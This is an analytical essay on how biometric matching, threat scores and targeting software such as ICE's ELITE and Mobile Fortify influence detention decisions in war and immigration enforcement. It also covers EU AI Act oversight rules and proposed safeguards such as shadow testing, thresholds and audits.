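A soldier at a checkpoint may have two minutes to decide whether to hold a driver, based only on the driver's face, a name that could be false and an alert on a screen. The Dane County judge also had only minutes for each case, but he could consult court records and question the lawyers.

Hesitating can also be more dangerous in the field than in court. A soldier who lets a driver go may never find him again, and if the alert is right, the car might contain a bomb. The soldier therefore has good reasons to act on an alert that a judge, who can ask for another document when unsure, would want to investigate first.

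A review board can later release the driver but cannot undo the capture, and it may repeat the mistake that led to it. If the soldier records "watchlist match" as the reason for the capture, the board's file begins with the match. Board members may then assume that the soldier established who the driver was, when the soldier only read an alert.

### Biometric records in Afghanistan and Iraq

Coalition forces in Afghanistan collected fingerprints, iris scans and facial photographs from almost nine million people, according to Pejic's essay for the Lieber Institute. A US programme in Iraq enrolled about two million. The forces in Afghanistan checked detainees against watchlists and evidence of insurgent activity to achieve what the military called "identity dominance". Matching showed whether a person was already in the records, and commanders then decided whether to detain or release them.

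A biometric match can be better evidence than a risk score because it may concern the person's own conduct. If a man's fingerprint is on the tape inside a bomb, he may have built the bomb or only sold the tape, but an interrogator can ask him how the fingerprint got there. A match to a watchlist is weaker evidence because it shows only that someone once had a reason, good or bad, to list him.

Pejic's summary is second-hand. It is good evidence that the programmes were very large, but it has no figures on wrong matches or on how often commanders released someone despite a match, so it cannot show whether the databases displaced the commanders' judgement.

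She also describes reports that the Taliban took over American-built databases and devices in 2021 and used them to find, detain or execute people who had worked for the former government's security forces. Accurate matching protects people from mistaken identity, but in these cases a correct match put people in danger because they were on a list that should never have been made.

Biometrics can also help detainees. Pejic points out that they let an army correctly register prisoners of war and interned civilians even when names are false or very common, which can help it send the required information to the ICRC's tracing agency sooner.

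### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even an accurate biometric matcher can produce mostly false alerts if few of the people it scans are on the watchlist. Suppose soldiers scan 10,000 people at a checkpoint, 10 of whom are on the list. The matcher finds 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of everyone else, which is about 50 people. The soldiers receive about 59 alerts, and only 9 of them, or about 15 percent, are correct.

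The same matcher is far more reliable when more of the people in front of it are on the list, as the table shows.

| People on the list, out of 10,000 scanned | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 200 | 180 | 49 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 45 | 95% |

The last row might describe people soldiers captured in a raid on an armed group's base. A soldier who learned to trust the matcher there would be badly misled by the same software at an ordinary checkpoint. Telling soldiers that the matcher is "99.5 percent accurate" would make this worse, because most would take that to mean an alert is almost certainly right.

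The size of the database matters too. If the chance of a false match with any one record is *f*, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match in a search of *N* records is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

With *f* at one in ten million, a search of a 10,000-name watchlist gives a false match about once in 1,000 searches. A search of nine million records, roughly the number enrolled in Afghanistan, gives at least one false match about 59 percent of the time. Operators can require a closer resemblance before the system reports a match, but the system will then miss more people who are in the records.

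### Israeli checkpoints and intercepted conversations

Pejic writes that before October 2023 Israel used facial recognition extensively in the occupied Palestinian territories to control movement and identify suspects for arrest, and that it has since expanded its use of AI.

The Washington Post described one of these tools in 2021, relying partly on accounts from former soldiers. Soldiers in the West Bank photographed Palestinians with a phone app called Blue Wolf, which searched a database and displayed a colour indicating whether to detain the person, arrest them or let them go. The app therefore recommended an action as well as identifying the person. A soldier who sees only a colour cannot tell whether it reflects a recent arrest order or an old entry that nobody has reviewed. The soldier still carried out any seizure, but whoever set the colour may have made the decision. The army told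 the newspaper that its work in the area was part of routine security operations and the fight against terrorism, and declined to discuss its capabilities.

In 2024 the New York Times reported that Israeli forces were using facial recognition in Gaza and that, according to unnamed Israeli officials, the technology had sometimes wrongly marked civilians as wanted members of Hamas. The Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha was among the people soldiers picked out after a scan at a checkpoint. They interrogated him and later let him go. The army said it makes significant efforts to minimise harm to people not involved in the fighting.

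The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported in 2025 that an Israeli intelligence unit had trained a language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations so that officers could ask it questions about the people under surveillance. It was unclear whether the unit had begun using the model. The army would not discuss specific tools but said professional staff take part in its intelligence process.

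An officer who used such a model would still decide whether to seek an arrest, but might do so without hearing the conversation. Suppose a man says on the phone that he will "bring the pipes on Thursday", and the model's summary describes him as arranging a delivery of weapon parts. The officer could find out that he is a plumber by listening to the rest of the call, but not by relying on the model's summary.

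These reports rely heavily on insiders, many of them unnamed. They can describe how a tool worked in their unit, but they are poorly placed to know how often it was wrong across a whole territory.

### Lists of people to detain in Xinjiang

The most direct published evidence of a computer-generated list leading to mass detention comes from Xinjiang, in western China, where there was no armed conflict. Police there used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined data from checkpoints, cameras, telephones and other sources and flagged people as suspicious.

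In 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the *China Cables*, leaked official documents that included bulletins about the platform. According to one bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during a single week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps, which they called "education and training", and placed another 706 in criminal detention, together about two-thirds of the people flagged.

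Officers were supposed to investigate the names before sending anyone to a camp. But the bulletins also instructed them to send some people for "concentrated" training when they could not rule out suspicion. Suppose officers receive 100 names under such a rule. If they find evidence against 5, clear 20 and learn nothing useful about the other 75, they must detain 80 people, 75 of them only because they were flagged.

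The Chinese embassy in London called the documents fabricated, and the government has described the centres as vocational training to prevent terrorism. Leaked instructions are stronger evidence of how the authorities meant the platform to work than an outsider's account. But the figures cover only one week and do not show how often officers disagreed with the platform. Some people may have avoided detention only because officers could not find them.

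### ELITE and the choice of where to look

ICE's ELITE, a tool built by the company Palantir, fills a map with possible targets for deportation and displays a file on each one, as 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* revealed from internal ICE material and testimony. It does not identify faces or rate how dangerous someone is. Some of the addresses it uses come from the Department of Health and Human Services. Fortune (2026) reports that these include data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

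Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest* describes a tool that gives each address a score from 0 to 100 for how likely a target is to be there. An officer can select one person, or draw a boundary around a neighbourhood and see everyone the tool places inside it. Officers use the scores to decide which addresses to visit and to see where targets cluster.

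A high score for an address is not evidence about any particular person found nearby. Suppose an officer draws a boundary around a neighbourhood of 4,000 people, and the tool shows 40 targets with an average score of 50. If the scores are accurate, about 20 of the targets live there. An agent who stops a resident at random has a 0.5 percent chance of stopping a target. The map may be a sensible guide to where to send a team, but it gives the team no reason to stop that resident.

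In its inventory entry *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, DHS claims that ELITE only supplies addresses for officers to check. This is compatible with the other accounts, because the entry covers the AI component and 404 Media describes the whole system. But checking that a model copied an address correctly is different from checking that the person still lives there, or that ICE has grounds to arrest them. According to Fortune, neither DHS nor Palantir answered its questions about how ICE uses the tool.

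A lawsuit in Oregon provides better evidence, because officers had to testify about an actual operation. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes the judge's findings of February 2026. ELITE, which one officer compared to Google Maps, plotted people with an "immigration nexus". This could mean any earlier contact with immigration authorities and could include people who had since become citizens. The judge highlighted testimony that the leads were generally "not accurate".

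In the operation at the centre of the case, a field office directed agents to an apartment complex in Woodburn. An agent called the complex "target rich" because several vehicles there belonged to people with a criminal or immigration record. The team checked number plates, saw a man get into a white van and found that its registered owner was on a target list. They followed the van without confirming who was driving. The judge found their later claims about possible smuggling unfounded and pretextual.

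People made most of the choices, including the town, the building and the van, and nothing in the testimony indicates that ELITE recommended an arrest. The software made it easy to start with a place and look for someone to arrest there, but the law required a judgement about each person. Another agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day, which would have discouraged careful checks even without the map.

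Government lawyers replied that a January memo from ICE's acting director had resolved the problem by telling agents to assess and document the likelihood of escape before every warrantless arrest. The judge doubted that agents had been doing so. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, his order prohibits such arrests in Oregon unless the agent first finds probable cause to believe that the particular person is likely to escape before a warrant is available.

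The order is preliminary, and ICE appealed in April. Habeas Dockets' *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* records that the judge certified the case as a class action on 24 June. ICE appealed that decision too, according to Public Citizen, which represents the plaintiffs in the appeal.

### Mobile Fortify and the woman with two names

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that lets immigration agents photograph a face and compare it with government records. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) runs it, and ICE has access. In an email quoted by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, ICE told officers to use the app on people "whose identity ICE officers do not know". Illinois and Chicago, which sued over the app in January 2026, allege that ICE has used it in the field more than 100,000 times, according to Vanderbilt Law School. If the app had the hypothetical false alert rate from the checkpoint example, 100,000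 scans of people who aren't in the records would produce 500 wrong alerts.

One known mistake comes from the Oregon operation. An officer photographed M-J-M-A-, who later brought the case, and the app returned a "similar person". The officer was not sure it was her. The app matched a second photograph to someone else. The judge noted that only a fingerprint could settle who she was.

404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports that the app returned two different names for the same woman, both wrong, according to a CBP official's testimony. It also reports that ICE had told lawmakers the app gives a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status, which officers should trust over a birth certificate. The testimony contradicts that claim. The officer in Woodburn at least recognised that the first result was doubtful, but an officer who believed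 ICE's claim would have had to accept two incompatible answers.

According to 404 Media, agents had already detained her when they scanned her face, so the match cannot explain why they stopped her. Despite the officer's doubts, ICE moved her to a detention centre in Tacoma, Washington, the same day. She asked the court for release two days later, and ICE had let her go by the hearing on 4 November, five days after her arrest.

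According to Vanderbilt Law School, DHS told the Washington Post that it has formal privacy oversight and strict limits on who can see, use and keep the data. Those rules can protect people from misuse of their photographs, but they do not help an agent decide whether a match is right. Biometric Update describes a critical report on DHS that cites documents showing that officials conditionally approved facial recognition tools despite questions about whether anyone had tested them adequately.

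Human Rights Watch's *Technology Expands ICE's Capacity for Abuse* (2026) warns that the tools could lead to more wrongful targeting. It also documents agents driving to the homes of people who had observed immigration operations in Minnesota. Those cases suggest that agents could find the observers' addresses, but don't indicate which tool they used.

### What to check before a seizure

An officer who receives an alert should first confirm that the person is the one in the record, using evidence other than the original match. Suppose the soldiers at the checkpoint take fingerprints after each of their 59 alerts, and the fingerprint check confirms 90 percent of correct matches but only 0.5 percent of false ones. On average, about 8 of the 9 correct alerts and 0.25 of the 50 false ones would pass the check, so about 97 percent of the confirmed alerts would be right.

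This works only if the two methods make unrelated mistakes. Running a second photograph through the same software is a much poorer check, because a man who resembles his wanted brother in one photograph will probably resemble him in the next. If two photographs give conflicting results, as in Woodburn, that is still a strong reason to doubt both results.

The officer should then find out why the person is on the list, who put them there and whether the reason still applies. If 2 of the 10 people on the checkpoint's watchlist should have been removed months ago, correctly identifying those two would still lead soldiers to the wrong people. A useful alert would therefore show the date and reason for the entry as well as the name.

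Finally, the officer needs a lawful ground for this seizure. In Oregon, knowing exactly who M-J-M-A- was would not have shown that she was likely to escape before an agent could get a warrant. Interning a civilian in occupied territory requires imperative reasons of security, and a name on a list does not establish such reasons.

Soldiers at a checkpoint under fire may not have time for all of this, and may reasonably search a car first and ask about the watchlist entry later. Lack of time is a much weaker excuse once the person is unarmed and under guard, or when agents have planned an operation around an apartment complex.

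### Threat scores for internment

A threat score would be used after a biometric match, when officers or a board decide whether to intern someone or continue the internment. Pejic reports that there are no publicly confirmed cases of detention by algorithm alone. This may partly reflect a lack of interest, as she writes that military planners treat detention as an afterthought compared with targeting and that companies can earn far more from weapons. But Deeks noted in 2019 that armed forces might already be using predictive tools in classified settings, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that none exist.

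Deeks, Bridgeman and Pejic, the three lawyers who have written most directly about such scores, all warn of a "portability trap". The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian and his co-authors introduced the term for the mistake of using an algorithm built for one social setting in another, where it may mislead or do harm.

The Public Safety Assessment relies heavily on court records. In an American county, a person with an empty record usually has not been convicted, but an army that cannot read a region's court records cannot assume this about the people it captures there. Suppose it captures two men of the same age, one who has farmed all his life and one who has fought for an armed group for ten years. The army can find no record for either man, so a formula that treats missing records as a clean history gives both the same low score.

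The builders could replace court records with intelligence reports, telephone contacts and social media, but Pejic thinks these substitutes may be far less reliable. Deeks's explanation is that nobody tests a military label of "threat" as rigorously as a conviction, for which the state must produce substantial evidence, or even an arrest, which requires probable cause.

Weak labels can also make a bad model look good. Suppose an army holds 1,000 people, of whom 200 are dangerous. Its officers label those 200 as threats, but a dishonest informant leads them to label 200 harmless people as threats too. A model that learns to reproduce the labels perfectly will appear 100 percent accurate when the army tests it against its own files, yet half of the people it flags will be harmless. Collecting more files from the same informant would not reveal the mistake.

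Good data would be hard to collect. Bridgeman observes that some communities are wary of giving information to their own police, so an occupying army can expect even less from people on the other side of a war. American officers told Deeks that their data was scattered across many systems. She suggested preserving it in a usable form and adding records from criminal cases and allies. Allies, however, might hesitate to share information that could later train a detention or targeting tool.

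Conditions can also change faster than a team can build and test a model. Suppose that in spring, frequent calls to a militia commander are a good sign that someone supports attacks on the army. The army spends six months training a model on those calls. By autumn the militia has changed sides, and the model gives its highest scores to people who now help the army. A bail formula can become outdated too, but the conditions it relies on rarely reverse so quickly.

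Human boards have the same problems. A board that reads the dishonest informant's reports will also intern harmless people, and its members may understand the local alliances no better than the model's builders do. Bridgeman therefore asks whether a tool would be more accurate, cheaper or faster than the flawed existing procedures. This is a fair standard, but the army lacks the reliable data on outcomes needed to apply it. The board also has a practical advantage, because someone can tell its members when the militia changes sides, and they can disregard the old telephone calls the same day.

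Deeks sees another benefit in trying to build a tool, because the army would have to decide how many false positives it will tolerate, a question a board can leave unanswered for years. But an army could debate this without using the resulting model on anyone.

### Which civilian findings apply in war?

Effect sizes measured in civilian courts should not be assumed to hold for internment. An internment board might follow a tool much more often than the Dane County judge did, or might distrust it and rarely follow it. The accuracy of bail tools is an even weaker guide for an army, because it depends on court records that are missing in war.

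The findings about hierarchy and blame are more likely to apply. ICE officers, like soldiers, answer to superiors who can overrule them, and before 2017 they almost never overrode the tool's advice to detain. An officer on an internment board may fear being held responsible for releasing a man who then kills soldiers, which is a stronger pressure than most bail judges face. Rejecting a tool's advice to intern such a man would probably take considerable courage.

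Dutch probation officers used OxRec for years without discovering its errors. An army using a secret model on people whose language its officers do not speak would have even fewer chances to notice a similar fault.

Board members at a six-monthly review have time to read the file, so they could record their own view before seeing the score, a practice associated with better predictions in the pretrial experiments. A soldier at a checkpoint can hardly do this, because the alert is often the reason the soldier looks at the driver.

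## Safeguards in law and procedure, and what is known of how they work

A soldier who looks at a driver only because of a software alert cannot form a view of the driver before seeing the alert, so others have to protect the driver by testing the software beforehand and reviewing the capture afterwards. Lawyers and regulators have proposed safeguards for every stage of a detention case, but researchers have tested few of them. There is more evidence that failures happen than that safeguards prevent them.

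### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's examples include tools for estimating whether a detained young suspect will reoffend, and tools that inform parole, prison and criminal court decisions. The tool for young suspects counts as high-risk even though officials consider other information and make the final decision. In the United States, by contrast, DHS has cited human review as a reason to class some of its tools as not high-impact.

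For migration, the European Commission's guidance lists surveillance towers that alert border patrols to people, and software that tracks identified people in detention areas. It does not list a tool that advises whether to detain a migrant, but its category for tools that score the migration or security risk a person poses seems broad enough to include one. The guidance was still in draft in May 2026.

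These duties may not cover some influential software. The European Commission would exempt a system that collects and pre-sorts convictions and probation reports for an official, because it considers this work preparation for the official's own assessment. That is reasonable only if the system leaves out nothing important. One of the migration examples also describes a rule-based engine as not being an AI system, so a points formula like ICE's Risk Classification Assessment might fall outside the Act altogether.

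The European Commission's *Article 14*, the main rule on human oversight, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, reject their output and stop them. The design must also enable these people "to remain aware" of automation bias. This is a modest aim, since people can know about a bias and still have it, and the article does not require anyone to measure how often overseers catch errors. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

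Article 14 is stricter about identifying people remotely from biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each of them would wrongly accept 20 percent of false matches, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only 4 percent. If the second person trusts the first, the figure stays at 20 percent. But EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum authorities, which are the authorities most likely to detain someone because of a match.

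None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to AI used in areas such as policing, migration and justice, which cover nearly all detention tools. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation also softened a separate duty to train staff. Organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

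Tools already in use when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A prison service that introduces a tool in November 2027 could therefore wait until 2030, while one that introduces a tool in January 2028 would have to comply at once. Whether moving a threshold counts as a significant design change is arguable. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, AI components of the EU's own large databases that were in service before August 2027 have until the end of 2030 to comply.

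### Military tools and voluntary commitments

The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) justifies this partly on the ground that public international law governs defence policy. This leaves a gap for internment, because the treaties do not mention algorithms.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. A tool that an army uses on internees and the police use on criminal suspects is not exclusively military, so the police would have difficulty claiming the exclusion. Intelligence work is harder to classify because, according to Verfassungsblog, national security and public security are difficult to tell apart in practice.

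States have also made non-binding political commitments on military AI. The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. Endorsing states undertake to review the legality of military AI, train users to resist automation bias, and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The *Blueprint for Action*, which about 60 states endorsed in Seoul in 2024, says that humans remain responsible for the use of military AI. Neither document mentions detention. A state could reasonably apply their general principles to an internment tool, but it would have to work out for itself what they require of a review board.

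### Green's criticism of human oversight

Article 14 assumes that a person with suitable training and controls can catch a tool's mistakes. Ben Green, who ran the volunteer experiments with Yiling Chen, disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people generally cannot do what the policies require. He argues that such policies can even do harm, because an official's presence makes a flawed tool seem safe to adopt and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for its errors.

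*Loomis* illustrates the problem. The warnings and additional reasons that the court required gave judges no way to check the secret formula.

Green would require an agency to show, before adopting a tool, that using an algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the kind of human oversight it proposes. The agency would then need public review and democratic approval.

The evidence on how people use these tools is less bleak than Green suggests. The Dane County judge usually kept his own decision when he disagreed with the tool, and he set unnecessary cash bail less often than the tool alone would have. But overruling a tool does not necessarily reveal its faults. Dutch probation officers often departed from OxRec, and this did not expose its errors.

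A defender of the AI Act could also reply that human oversight is only one of its requirements. Article 14 particularly addresses risks that remain after developers have met the others, which include rules on data and accuracy. Green's criticism is therefore more damaging where human review excuses an agency from other duties, as it has at DHS.

Democratic approval also has weaknesses as a safeguard. Louisiana's legislature openly passed the law that stops its parole board from releasing anyone against the TIGER score. In war, an army may refuse to discuss a tool's details in public.

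Besides looking for a tool's errors, officials can hear that a detainee's circumstances have changed, and a court can hold them responsible for an unlawful decision. If a government removed the official because oversight was imperfect, the detainee would face the same flawed tool with nobody to persuade. This is consistent with Green's objection, which is to treating the official's presence as enough to justify the tool.

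McGregor took a similar position on military detention in 2019. She thinks human involvement is insufficient unless the person is effective, which depends on how well they understand the algorithm and how much weight they give it. Others had told her that armed forces would defer less to a score than civilian judges do, because they are used to taking risks. She answered that armed forces should monitor and test for deference anyway.

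### Legal review before use

Even an accurate tool can assess something other than what the law requires, and legal review is meant to catch this before anyone relies on the tool. States that have joined Additional Protocol I must review new weapons, means and methods of warfare, but a program that scores detainees is not obviously any of these. Hackett and Comninos instead derive a duty to review such programs from the promise in the Geneva Conventions to "respect and ensure respect" for their rules. A state that rejected this duty because the promise does not mention reviews would still need some other way to know that its tool was lawful.

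Hackett and Comninos want states to review a tool during its design, before its first use, and whenever its purpose, setting or legal framework changes. For example, an army might score internees by how likely they are to attack guards, to decide where in the camp to house them. If a review board later used the same score to decide whom to release, it could make serious mistakes. A man who fights with guards because the army interned him by mistake would score high, although he might be no danger at home.

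The rules also differ between groups of detainees. Software that controls movement inside a high-security prison may be unsuitable for prisoners of war, because their detention is not a punishment and they should have extensive freedom of movement within their camp. Pejic's essay for the Lieber Institute describes a disagreement over whether compelling prisoners of war to provide biometric data, such as fingerprints, violates the Third Geneva Convention's ban on coercing them to obtain information. The American and Norwegian military manuals authorise or require biometric registration, but the ICRC's 2020 commentary implies that an army needs a specific purpose before taking DNA from every prisoner.

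A good review might find errors like the one about protection orders in ICE's software, which a lawyer could have noticed by comparing the software's rules with the statute. There is no comparable evidence on how often reviews find such errors. A military lawyer may also hesitate to block a tool that commanders want.

### Shadow testing

In a shadow test, a tool runs on real cases, but the people deciding those cases do not see its output. Experts compare the output with the decisions afterwards, and the agency then adopts, changes or abandons the tool. Hackett and Comninos recommend shadow tests in addition to military exercises, which cannot reproduce every situation or the behaviour of a real enemy.

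Suppose a board reviews 1,000 internees and releases 600. The tool, running in the background, would have kept 100 of those 600 interned and predicted that 30 of the 100 would join an attack. If only 5 do, the tool greatly overestimates danger in this group, and the army has learned this without interning anyone on the tool's advice. The army learns much less about the 400 people the board did not release. If the tool would have freed 150 of them, nobody can observe whether those 150 would have joined an attack.

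Dane County provides some civilian evidence that this kind of comparison is useful. Researchers there could estimate how the tool would have performed alone, but only because a human had made the decisions and released many people whom the tool would not have released.

A shadow test cannot show how officials will react to the tool's advice, because they do not see it. But it records how often their decisions match that advice, which the agency will need later to measure how much officials respond to the advice once they see it. If the tool's data or the conflict changes, the agency has to repeat the test.

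### Who sets the threshold

Someone must decide how likely future harm has to be before a tool recommends detention. Let *p* be the chance that a person will do harm if released, *H* the seriousness of that harm, and *W* the seriousness of detaining someone harmless. Weighing only these two errors, a tool should recommend detention when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *W*

which is the same as

*p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *H*)

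The threshold is 80 percent if detaining a harmless person is four times as bad as failing to prevent the harm, and 20 percent if it is a quarter as bad. No data set contains the values of *W* and *H*, so a programmer who chooses the threshold is making a policy decision. In internment, the threshold can determine only the tool's advice, because the legality of detention also depends on whether a milder measure would be enough.

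An accountable authority should therefore approve each threshold and each later edit, and record the date, the reason and the expected effect on the number of people detained. This is meant to prevent unannounced changes like ICE's edit of June 2017. That edit is good evidence that control over a tool's settings matters, but it does not show that publicity would have stopped the change, since ICE could have defended the stricter policy openly.

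An army might reasonably refuse to publish its exact threshold if an armed group could then coach its members to score below it. The army could still show the threshold to legislators or independent inspectors in confidence.

### Should a low score lead to release?

Deeks asks whether a military should release detainees with a low threat score unless an official makes a compelling case for keeping them. She leaves the question open. Such a rule would deliberately limit officials' discretion to detain, but not to release.

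The main argument for the rule is that a state has to justify internment but not release. The rule could also reduce officials' fear of blame, because an officer who follows it can share responsibility for a later attack with whoever adopted it.

Kentucky's experience suggests that the rule's effect would depend on its details. Judges there could reject a recommendation of release with a few spoken words, and often did. A requirement to make a compelling case, in writing and to someone independent, would probably have a larger effect, but no one has tested such a rule in internment.

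Suppose a tool gives 400 internees a low score, and 2 percent of people with such scores would join an attack. Without the rule, a board releases 150 of them. Under the rule, officials make a compelling case against 60, and the army releases the other 340. If the officials are no better than chance at choosing the 60, about 7 of the people released will join an attack instead of 3, and the army will have freed about 186 more harmless people. Reasonable people may disagree about whether this is worth it, but the rule at least makes the army consider the tradeoff.

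The rule would fail if low scores were unreliable, for example because the formula treated missing records as a clean history. It should therefore apply only when the file contains enough information to support a low score. Officials who dislike the releases could lower the cut-off until hardly anyone qualified, so the cut-off needs the same public control as any other threshold.

The rule could also harm people whose scores are not low. Officials may treat a medium score as a reason to detain, and a legislature may go further, as Louisiana's did with parole hearings. A release rule should state that a higher score creates no presumption in favour of detention, and an auditor should check whether people with medium scores begin to stay in custody longer.

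### Equal effort and individual reasons

Article 14 gives overseers the power to reject a tool's output, but does not regulate how much work rejection takes. When only rejections need an explanation, officials such as UK Home Office staff might accept bad advice to save time. Making acceptance and rejection take equal effort is meant to prevent this. The reasoning is plausible, but there are no figures on how much the extra work of explaining a rejection changes Home Office decisions.

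A release rule can make detention harder to order without making the tool's advice easier to follow than to reject, if the paperwork depends on the outcome instead of the advice. An officer would write full reasons for every detention and a short note for every release, whether or not the tool agreed.

The reasons must also be specific to the individual. "He told two witnesses on Monday that he would return to the bridge with explosives" describes one man's conduct, which he can dispute, whereas "high risk and no fixed address" could describe hundreds of people. A reviewer can test a written reason by asking whether it would still support detention without the score.

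Written reasons give a reviewer something to check, but they are less useful as evidence that the officer thought independently. An officer may read the score, decide to detain, and then search the file for a fact that supports the decision. The Dutch officers' written explanations, for example, did not expose OxRec's faults. An agency should therefore treat reasons as material for an audit, not as proof that the tool had little influence.

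### Disclosure and independent review

Disclosure lets detainees, who know most about their own lives, look for mistakes. In a useful notice, the authority would say that it used a tool, list the facts that most affected the result, and give the date of each fact. McGregor argues that people facing detention should be able to challenge both the decision and the algorithm's influence on it. Lawyers in Dane County could do this because they received the printout, but ICE withholds its tool's results even from the immigration judge.

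In armed conflict, the authority may have to protect its sources. It could then give the detainee a summary of the allegation and give the complete record to a security-cleared representative who can question the analysts. This would be only a partial remedy, because the representative may not know which innocent explanation to look for unless the detainee can suggest it.

The review body also needs to be independent, as Pejic argues in her essay for the Lieber Institute. Approval by a second official in the same hierarchy is a poor substitute. ICE's supervisors, for example, pushed decisions back toward the tool's advice after the 2017 edit.

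An independent board can still defer to a score if it reads the score first. In the pretrial experiments, volunteers did best when they recorded a provisional decision before seeing the score. For a board to work in that order, a clerk would have to remove references to the score from the file, such as an original officer's summary that begins with "high threat, 87 percent".

### A worked audit

An audit can test whether these procedures have kept officials' judgement independent. Suppose a tool recommends detention in two comparable sets of 100 files. Reviewers decide to release 20 people in the set where they do not see the recommendation, but only one in the set where they do.

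Without seeing the advice, reviewers would have decided differently from it in about 20 of the second 100 cases. With the advice, they did so in only one, so they gave way in about 19 of those 20 cases, or 95 percent. This suggests displacement, but the auditor has several things to examine before concluding that it occurred.

The auditor should first check how the agency divided the files. If it assigned them at random during the same weeks, the groups are probably similar. If the files without advice came from the previous year, a recent attack, rather than the advice, might explain why reviewers have become stricter. With only 100 files in each group, the true responsiveness could, by a rough calculation, be anywhere from about 63 to 99 percent. The advice almost certainly had a large effect, but the auditor should not treat 95 percent as exact.

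Next, the auditor should find out whether the tool gave reviewers new facts. It may have found a recent threat in a database that they could not see. Changing a decision because of that threat would be good judgement. To test this, the auditor can add the facts the tool relied on, but not its score or recommendation, to a third group of 100 files. The table shows two possible results.

| What reviewers see | People released if the facts persuade reviewers | People released if the recommendation persuades them |
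|---|---|---|
| The ordinary file | 20 | 20 |
| The file and the tool's facts | 3 | 19 |
| The file, the facts and the recommendation | 1 | 1 |

In the middle column, the facts account for 17 of the 19 changed decisions. In the right-hand column, the facts account for one and the recommendation accounts for the other 18.

The auditor should also check whether the advice was right. The 20 people released without advice provide valuable evidence because their later conduct can be observed. If one of them commits violence, the advice in the other group probably led reviewers to detain about 18 harmless people and one dangerous one. If 12 of them do, it probably led reviewers to detain about 11 dangerous people and 8 harmless ones. With so few people, these estimates would be uncertain, so an agency would need more cases before relying on them.

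An auditor can test whether reviewers check the tool's recommendations by adding invented files, which concern no real detainee, and planting an error in some of them, such as another person's conviction. Good results alone do not show this, because a reviewer who blindly follows an accurate tool will also do well. If reviewers reject the recommendation in 1 percent of the sound files and 70 percent of the faulty ones, they are catching most of the errors. If they reject 1 percent of both, the recommendation determines the outcome even when its facts are wrong.

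Finally, the auditor should look at how long reviewers have used the tool and how busy they are. Reviewers who have used it for years may have learned to imitate it, which would make its total influence larger than the audit suggests. If reviewers catch planted errors on quiet days but not on busy ones, the agency should give them more time before it pays for more training. The agency should also repeat the audit after every major edit to the tool, and the audit should cover recommendations to release as well as recommendations to detain.

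### Withdrawing a tool

An audit protects nobody if the agency keeps using the tool whatever the result. McGregor and her co-authors argue that authorities should not use an algorithm in decisions unless they can identify and end the harm it causes. Article 14's stop button lets an overseer interrupt a system, but an officer who stops it for one case may not have the authority to stop it for the whole agency. A senior official needs that authority, and the agency needs to set criteria in advance for when to use it. Otherwise, the agency can respond to each new fault by repairing the tool while continuing to use it.

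The Dutch probation service paused its use of the risk assessment tool OxRec in February 2026, which shows that such a tool can be withdrawn. Officers continued to assess risk, with a colleague checking their work. But the service had used OxRec since 2018, so the pause came long after it was needed. The government said nobody could now determine whether officers would have given different advice, which shows how hard it is to undo a faulty tool's effects.

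When people affected by a faulty tool are still in custody, an authority can remedy some of the harm. It can list everyone detained in line with the tool's recommendation and have a board reconsider each case without the score, starting with the people held longest. To do this, it needs records of which version of the tool was used in each case.

Staff must also be able to work without the tool. McGregor warns that an algorithm can displace an organisation's older ways of gathering evidence and assessing risk. After ten years of using one, an army might have few officers left who know how to interview an internee's neighbours. As a precaution, an agency could keep deciding a random tenth of cases without the tool, so that staff keep practising the older methods and audits have a continuing comparison group.
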